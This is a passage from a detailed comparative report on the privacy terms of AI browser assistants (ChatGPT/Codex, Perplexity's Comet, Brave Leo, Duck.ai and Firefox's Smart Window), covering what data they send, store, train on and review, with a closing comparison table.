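The Codex extension has the most detailed terms for browsing data. By default, Codex asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat or permanently. For browsing history, Codex has to ask every time, and the user can't allow access permanently, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*. Firefox, by contrast, runs a history search whenever the model requests one. Mozilla could copy OpenAI's approach, although a confirmation would annoy someone who has just asked about "the sneakers I looked at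 last week".

OpenAI stores what people do in Chrome only when it becomes part of the Codex conversation, and doesn't keep a separate, complete record. The stored activity can include page text, screenshots, summaries and history entries. In Claire's case, OpenAI could have the text of all five sneaker pages, including the greeting with her name, but should have no record of the news sites she read that morning.

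The usual ChatGPT and Codex settings then apply. In *How is data retained in the macOS app*, OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats and files within 30 days. It makes exceptions for data it has separated from the account and for legal or security obligations, such as the 2025 court order in the New York Times case. Chats the user doesn't delete apparently stay in their account, with no automatic deletion like Google's.

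Because users sign in, OpenAI can link conversations to their accounts. It also logs their IP addresses and browser details, according to Kaspersky's *Privacy settings in ChatGPT*. For personal accounts, OpenAI may train on conversations by default, and opting out affects only new conversations. It probably also allows some human review, since companies normally need people to check samples of training data and investigate abuse.

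OpenAI's guide to the desktop browser, *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, explains how to clear cookies and delete the browsing history but mentions no private mode. Deleting the history doesn't delete the chat, which may contain text from the same pages. Atlas had an Incognito mode that signed the user out of ChatGPT, but OpenAI still kept Incognito chats for 30 days, separately from the user's account, to detect abuse. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI can also keep these for a while.

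### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity is best known for an AI search engine that answers questions with links to its sources. It released its Comet browser to a limited group in July 2025 and more widely for Mac and Windows in October. An Android version followed on 20 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025).

When a user asks Comet's assistant a question, the browser sends Perplexity the open tab and relevant browsing history, according to *Perplexity launches Privacy Snapshot for Comet AI browser*, a report from November 2025. Passwords and other login details stay on the computer. Users can turn the assistant off or stop it from performing tasks on particular websites. Blocking tasks on a bank's website seems sensible, but it doesn't necessarily stop the assistant from reading the page.

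Perplexity's retention period for chats is harder to establish. According to the same report, it deletes "personal" queries after 30 days. Claire's question about sneakers might count as personal because it draws on her browsing history, but a question about how to treat a knee injury might not, even though it reveals more about her. Perplexity discloses that it stores data from its app for Slack, a workplace messaging service, indefinitely and deletes it on request. Comet is a different product and its terms may be stricter, but it would be risky to assume that Perplexity deletes every Comet chat after 30 days.

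Perplexity trains its models on searches from personal accounts by default, according to Anonyome Labs' *Perplexity AI data privacy*. Anonyome Labs sells privacy products, so it has an interest in making other companies' practices look bad, but a guide by DeleteMe, another privacy company, also describes a setting that users have to turn off to avoid training. The setting's name, "AI data retention", could mislead people, because turning it off keeps future activity out of training but doesn't stop Perplexity from storing the data it needs to run the service. Turning it off also can't remove earlier chats from models Perplexity has already trained.

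Perplexity can presumably link a signed-in user's chats to their account, as the other three companies can. It is unclear whether Perplexity's staff review ordinary Comet chats.

Conversations in Perplexity's Incognito Mode stay out of the user's account history and expire after 24 hours, whereas Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. A lawsuit filed in a US federal court on 1 April 2026 alleges that hidden tracking software may have sent users' searches to Meta and Google, even in Incognito Mode. Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's 'incognito mode' is a sham, lawsuit alleges* covered the case alongside other lawsuits against AI companies.

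These are allegations, not findings by a court, and they concern Perplexity's AI service in general rather than Comet specifically. If they are true, deleting chats after 24 hours would give users little protection, because it wouldn't affect copies other companies had already received.

### Why these companies store chats

When someone asks Gemini about a page in Chrome, Google runs the browser, the account, the assistant and the model. Mozilla runs only some of these for a Smart Window chat. Google therefore has several uses for a stored chat that Mozilla has given up or never had:

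1. It saves the chat to the user's account, so the user can open it on another device.
2. Its assistant draws on earlier chats to personalize new answers.
3. Its staff look at samples to find bad answers and suggest better ones.
4. It trains later models on the conversations and the reviewers' suggestions.

Microsoft and OpenAI use stored chats in broadly similar ways. A company can benefit from some of these uses without owning a model.

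Users also benefit from this. Microsoft gives the example of someone who plans a trip with Copilot and returns to the itinerary later. If Claire compared her sneakers in Gemini on her laptop, she could check the result on her phone in a shop. With Smart Window, the comparison would be stored only on her laptop, and she could lose it if the laptop broke. An assistant that remembers she is vegan can also leave out leather shoes without being told each time.

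The benefits of training are more spread out. One person's chat makes almost no difference to a model, but a company can use millions of real conversations to find where its assistant fails, including in less common languages. People who opt out still get the improved model, which makes opting out attractive to each user and may partly explain why the companies turn training on by default.

Storage on a company's servers also changes who could get hold of a chat. With Smart Window, the main risk is that someone with access to the user's computer reads the saved chats. With Gemini or Copilot, anyone who breaks into the account might read up to 18 months of conversations from anywhere. The company's reviewers may see some of them, and a court could order the company to hand them over. For someone who shares a laptop with an abusive partner, chats in a well-protected online account may be safer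 than chats saved in Firefox, provided the browser doesn't stay signed in.

Syncing alone doesn't require the company to be able to read the chats. Firefox already uses end-to-end encryption to sync bookmarks and passwords, and a browser company could do the same for conversations. The user's devices would decrypt the history and send only the relevant parts with a new question. A user who lost their devices and recovery key could lose the chats too, and the company couldn't search old conversations for abuse. But people would keep most of the benefits of a synced history.

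Personalization doesn't require a permanent profile on a server either. Smart Window keeps its memories on the user's computer, although Firefox still sends data to a server to create them. Training and human review are the uses that depend on the company having readable copies. Long default storage is therefore partly needed for a convenient assistant and partly a choice about what the company wants to do with the data.

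Advertising adds another incentive. In April 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said that one reason to build a browser was to learn what people do "outside the app", such as their purchases, travel and general browsing. According to *Perplexity's Comet browser raises privacy questions over data collection* (2025), he wanted to use this information to show "hyper-personalized" ads. His remarks don't prove that Comet uses chats this way. Microsoft already uses Copilot chats to personalize ads for users whose settings allow it. Google keeps Gemini chats separate from its very large advertising business for now, so its promise to announce any change matters.

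### Different terms for business customers

Companies and schools often get stricter terms than people with personal accounts. Microsoft doesn't train on what employees share with Copilot when they use a work account from Entra ID, Microsoft's login system for organizations. The employer also decides whether Copilot in Edge can use the content of web pages, and employees may see a request for consent.

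OpenAI doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu by default. Perplexity excludes its enterprise customers' data from training altogether, according to the security company Magic Mirror Security. Google has separate terms for work and school accounts, so the 18-month period and training rules for personal Gemini accounts may not apply to them.

These exceptions show that the companies can run their assistants without training on customers' chats. Business customers probably get them because they pay, have lawyers who read contracts, and can refuse to buy a product that might expose trade secrets. Individual users have far less bargaining power, and most of them probably never open the settings.

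Business terms do not guarantee zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, stores conversations. An employer's settings can also expand the data an assistant uses. Microsoft's 2026 notice to administrators, *M365 Copilot Search relevance using work browsing history*, describes a feature that shares employees' work browsing history from Edge with Copilot Search to improve its results. Administrators can disable the sharing for the whole organization. An employee who looks up a clinic in a work browser profile therefore has to consider the employer's settings as well as Microsoft's terms, and would be better off using a personal device.

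## Browser assistants that promise not to keep conversations

The closest equivalents to Smart Window come from Brave and DuckDuckGo, two smaller companies that also compete on privacy. Brave builds an assistant called Leo into its browser. DuckDuckGo, best known for its search engine, runs Duck.ai, which offers chatbots from several AI companies. Both promise not to keep ordinary chats on their servers or train models on them.

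DuckDuckGo's *Duck.ai Privacy Policy and Terms of Service* is dated 1 October 2026. DuckDuckGo's help page, *How does Duck.ai protect my privacy?*, is undated but lists models as recent as GPT-6.2 Sol, so it is probably newer. Brave's browser privacy notice is also undated. It doesn't mention the encryption Brave announced for one of Leo's models on 15 October 2026, so it probably predates that change.

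### What Leo sends and saves

When a user asks a general question, Brave receives the question and the earlier conversation. If the user asks for a summary, Brave also receives the content of the pages they are viewing, including any highlighted text. To organize tabs, Leo sends the titles and addresses of all open tabs outside private windows. Its history mode adds titles, addresses and passages of text from matching pages in the user's tab history.

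Claire could probably use history mode to ask about last week's sneakers. Brave would then receive much the same kind of data as Mozilla does, and its notice gives no limit on the number of matching pages.

According to Brave, Leo automatically saves chats and their associated pages on the user's device. The saved chats are encrypted, which should help if someone copies the files, but probably not if that person can open the same browser profile. Brave gives no expiry period. Users can delete chats with "Clear Leo data", turn off chat history, or use temporary chats, which Brave says Leo doesn't save.

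Clearing the browsing history removes page content from saved chats, but apparently leaves the questions and answers. Leo has no chat history in private windows. Smart Window has neither a temporary chat nor a private version.

Brave may cache large prompts on its servers to improve performance, and promises to delete them "within minutes". In its guide to using Leo, however, Brave promises not to store conversations after it generates a response. In *What are the differences between Leo's AI Models?*, it says it discards conversation data when the chat session ends, which could be much later.

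Brave's notice mentions only feedback as a way for chat text to reach its staff. Clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button sends Brave the full conversation, which it keeps for a year. In *Leo Feedback Button UX Issue*, a user on Brave's forum complained that the buttons are easy to press by accident and that a click can't be undone. Mozilla also keeps feedback for a year, but Firefox shows a preview and sends the chat only when the user presses submit.

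### Differences between Leo's models

For most models, Brave's Leo works much like Smart Window. Brave's servers receive the prompt in readable form and pass it to a model without the user's IP address. *Building Browser AI*, McAlister's June 2025 roadmap for Leo, lists both this proxy and zero data retention as finished.

Since 30 June 2025, Brave has claimed to host every Leo model itself, including Anthropic's Claude, and to share no data with the models' makers. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, so Brave probably uses Claude through a cloud company, which would also process the prompts. Brave doesn't name this company.

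GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an exception. The company NEAR AI runs it for Brave, so Z.ai should not receive the prompts. Leo protects these chats with Oblivious HTTP and confidential computing. Brave runs the relay that hides the user's IP address, and only NEAR AI's protected hardware should be able to decrypt the prompt.

The model can still search the web. According to *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф* ("No magic, pure hardware paranoia") (Antipov, 2026), it sends queries to Brave's own search engine from inside the protected hardware. Brave claims this doesn't reveal the text of the conversation.

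Users have to select GLM 5.3 Flash to get this protection, and the feature is still in beta. In *GLM 5.1 with TEE*, a thread on Brave's forum about an earlier version, someone who appears to work for Brave said the company doesn't protect every model this way because it relies on an outside host, which makes expansion expensive, and because the protected models can be slower and lack some features. Most Leo chats therefore probably still use the ordinary design.

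### Whether Brave can read the encrypted chats

Brave wrote in its summary of the October launch that "even Brave can't read them, and you can verify it". It is fair to say that the design prevents Brave from reading them, but premature to say that users can verify this.

Antipov explains that Brave's servers, rather than the user's browser, currently check that NEAR AI's hardware is genuine and running the right code. The browser therefore relies on Brave when it accepts an encryption key. Brave, or someone who hacked its servers, could in principle supply a different key and read the prompts. Brave plans to move the check into the browser and publish a log of the keys, which would make a substituted key much harder to hide.

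The company also hasn't finished the check on the model itself. In its announcement, reproduced in *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, Brave says the check confirms "the integrity of the model", but Antipov reports that it doesn't yet prove which weights the server has loaded. This affects answer quality more than privacy, because the surrounding code determines whether the server saves the prompt.

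Protected hardware also doesn't rule out leaks. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter disconnected three model hosts after a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to detect misuse. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware. NEAR AI was not one of the three.

Even with these gaps, the October design is a clear improvement on the first version, which Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* introduced in November 2025 in a test release of the browser. The first version aimed to remove the need to trust the company running the model. The October design also tries to keep the text from Brave. Smart Window has no equivalent protection against Mozilla.

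### What Duck.ai sends and saves

DuckDuckGo's documents describe users submitting typed prompts, uploaded files and images, and speech to Duck.ai. They don't mention any access to open tabs or browsing history. To compare the five sneakers, Claire would probably have to find the pages and provide their text herself, which is less convenient but means she would know what she was sending.

Like Mozilla, DuckDuckGo forwards prompts from its own IP address. It first removes the user's IP address and other personal metadata. Its policy states that nobody, "including us", can tell who submitted a prompt. This is slightly overstated, because a prompt can contain the user's name. DuckDuckGo's servers also must receive the user's IP address before they can remove it, so users still rely on the company not to record it.

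Duck.ai saves recent chats on the user's device by default. Some browsers delete these chats if nobody has opened them for a while. Users can turn off saving, delete single chats, or erase them all with the Fire Button. DuckDuckGo doesn't describe a separate temporary mode, but turning off saving should have a similar effect.

Duck.ai can also sync chats between devices. If a user turns this on, DuckDuckGo stores encrypted chats, and only the user's devices have the key. It deletes the chats after 18 months without access. Smart Window doesn't offer syncing, so Duck.ai is more convenient in this respect, and it still doesn't give the company readable transcripts.

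If someone shares a chat as feedback, DuckDuckGo stores and reviews it. It gives no deletion period, unlike Mozilla and Brave.

### Mistral's terms with DuckDuckGo

One of Duck.ai's free models is Mistral Small 4, the model that Mistral supplies for Smart Window. DuckDuckGo requires its model providers to delete prompts and answers immediately after replying, and publishes the exceptions:

| Provider | Models | Exceptions to zero data retention |
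|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Small 4 | None |
| Tinfoil | gpt-oss-120B and Gemma 4 31B | None |
| Azure | Backup for OpenAI and Anthropic models | None |
| OpenAI | Four GPT models | Up to one hour in short-term memory, and separate terms for voice |
| Anthropic | Three Claude models | Up to one hour in short-term memory, or longer if the law requires it or to combat malicious use |

Uploaded images and files are a further exception. An outside company scans them for child sexual abuse material, and that company, and in some cases the model provider, keeps and reports flagged files. Text prompts don't go through this scan.

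The first row is the best public evidence of what Mistral may have agreed to with Mozilla. It shows that Mistral has accepted zero data retention without exceptions for the same model and a very similar service. DuckDuckGo also lists Mistral as the provider, which makes it somewhat more likely that Mistral runs the model for Smart Window. But Mozilla has a separate contract, and its terms could be different.

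The last two rows show why Mozilla should publish a similar table. DuckDuckGo marks OpenAI and Anthropic as offering zero data retention, yet both may hold chats in memory for up to an hour, and Anthropic may keep some longer. Smart Window's providers could have comparable exceptions that users don't know about.

DuckDuckGo labels Tinfoil's models "zero provider visibility" because Tinfoil uses confidential computing. The label covers only Tinfoil. DuckDuckGo's servers also process messages for statistics, and uploaded files go outside the encrypted channel to the company that scans them. Mistral probably replaced gpt-oss-120B in Smart Window. Tinfoil hosts that model on Duck.ai, so people who want to keep using it can get stronger protection there against access by the model's host.

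DuckDuckGo's policy and help page differ on retention. The policy requires providers to delete data once they no longer need it to answer, "at most within 30 days", with limited exceptions for safety and legal compliance. It also names together.ai, a provider missing from the help page, so the 30-day limit may be left over from older agreements. The policy refers users to a privacy dialog in each chat for any stricter terms.

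A 30-day limit is much weaker than immediate deletion, but Mozilla's Smart Window Privacy Notice sets no limit for model providers. DuckDuckGo also asks for a narrower license, which is not "perpetual" or "irrevocable" and lets it use prompts only to process them, provide the answers and comply with the law.

### How the companies study chats they don't keep

Mozilla, Brave and DuckDuckGo all want to know what people use their assistants for. Mozilla uses a model to label some conversations. Brave and DuckDuckGo have similar systems, which they explain more openly than Mozilla does.

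Brave records the broad category of a question, its language and the model used. It combines these with other users' data through two systems, STAR and Nebula, which are meant to reveal totals without exposing individuals. For example, Brave might learn what share of people use Leo for creative writing, but not who they are or what they wrote.

In the first of DuckDuckGo's two methods, its servers convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They find the closest match in a public collection of chatbot conversations, discard the embedding, and keep the matching public prompt. If a user asked about recovering from knee surgery, DuckDuckGo might store a stranger's question on the same subject. A close match could reveal roughly what the user asked, but nothing about who they are.

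In the second method, DuckDuckGo takes a random sample of messages and sorts them into about 40 topics, such as health or shopping. It stores the topic with the hour, the model, and the user's plan, platform, approximate country and language.

DuckDuckGo's sampling has three advantages over the labeling in Mozilla's June 2026 code:

- It samples single messages, while Firefox sends a conversation.
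- The company that answered the message also labels it, so no other model provider receives the text. Mozilla may use a different model for labeling.
- It stores no identifier with the topic. Mozilla's labels include a chat identifier, which connects them to other usage data.

DuckDuckGo and Brave also tell users about these systems in their privacy documents, unlike Mozilla.

### Accounts and browsing history

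Smart Window requires a Mozilla account. The free version of Brave's Leo doesn't require an account, and DuckDuckGo's documents don't mention one for Duck.ai's free models. Brave still limits how much free users can ask, so enforcing usage limits doesn't necessarily require identifying users.

Leo Premium, which costs $14.99 a month, requires an account, but Brave gives subscribers "unlinkable tokens" that prove they have paid without revealing which subscriber is making a request. DuckDuckGo also has paid plans, with separate privacy policies for subscribers.

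Leo, like Smart Window, can use browsing history to answer a question. Smart Window also uses history to build a profile in the background, in the form of memories, but Brave's notice doesn't describe any such process. Brave's *Leo personalization, model updates, and more* invites users to add their name and interests themselves, and promises that this data "will never leave your device". That promise is hard to reconcile with a remote model that uses the details in its answers, unless Brave means only the saved copy. Mozilla's claim that memories are "not accessible" has a similar problem.

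### Whether Smart Window differs from "most AI assistants"

On the Firefox product page, Mozilla claims that "unlike most AI assistants" it doesn't keep chat transcripts, train models on conversations or sell users' data.

The claim about transcripts is fair. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI save ordinary chats on their servers by default, and Perplexity appears to do the same. Only Brave and DuckDuckGo make a promise similar to Mozilla's. The claim is almost certainly stronger if "most" counts users rather than products, because ChatGPT and Gemini have far more users than Leo and Duck.ai.

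The claim about training is also fair for personal accounts. The same four companies train on conversations by default, although Microsoft makes some exceptions.

The claim about selling data has much less support, because the larger companies' terms don't show that most of them sell chats. Microsoft uses conversations to choose ads, but that is different from selling transcripts to advertisers. Brave says it doesn't sell personal data.

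*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) examined the websites and mobile apps of nine AI chat services. It found that several, though perhaps not most, passed chat titles, prompts or screenshots to other companies, often with identifiers that could be traced to a user. Some of this sharing might count as a sale under California's broad definition. The study didn't test browser assistants.

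The comparison also covers only what Mozilla does with chats, not what model providers may keep or how much browsing data the assistant handles. It is little help to someone choosing between Firefox and Brave, because Brave makes all three promises too.

### Smart Window and six other assistants

The table covers personal accounts and default settings. "Shared chats" are those the user sends as feedback.

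| Assistant | Page and history data sent | Where chats are stored, and for how long | Can the company link chats to an account or IP address? | Trains models by default? | Human review | How to delete or opt out | Temporary or private mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Window | Active tab's address and title, pages and history the model requests, memories | User's computer, probably until deleted | Mozilla can; the model provider sees only Mozilla's address | No | Shared chats only | Delete chats and memories separately; turn off learning | None; it can't use private windows |
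| Leo | Pages for summaries, tab titles and addresses, history in history mode | User's device, no expiry given | No, according to Brave | No | Shared chats only | Clear Leo data; turn off chat history | Doesn't save the chat |
| Duck.ai | What the user submits; no history access described | User's device, until the user or browser deletes them | No, according to DuckDuckGo | No | Shared chats only | Fire Button; turn off saving | None described |
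| Gemini in Chrome | Current and shared tabs, relevant history addresses | Google, 18 months | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some chats | Delete chats; turn off Keep activity | Kept for 72 hours, no training |
| Copilot in Edge | Current page, open tabs, history | Microsoft, 18 months | Yes, if signed in | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with no opt-out | Delete chats; separate switch for training | No training if signed out |
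| ChatGPT's browser tools | Tabs and pages used in the chat; Codex asks before using history | OpenAI, apparently until deleted | Yes | Yes | Probably | Delete chats; separate switch for training | Not in the user's history, but OpenAI keeps it for a while |
| Comet | Open tab, relevant history | Perplexity, 30 days for "personal" queries, otherwise unclear | Presumably | Yes | Unclear | Turn off "AI data retention" to stop training | Expires after 24 hours |

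Smart Window has stricter terms than the four larger companies' assistants on storing chats, training on them and letting people read them, and roughly equal terms to Leo and Duck.ai. It also handles feedback more carefully than Leo, but has weaker options for people who don't want a saved copy.

Smart Window handles more data than Duck.ai because it can read tabs and search browsing history. Its data handling is closer to Leo's. The main differences are that Smart Window requires an account and, unless users turn this off, infers memories in the background.
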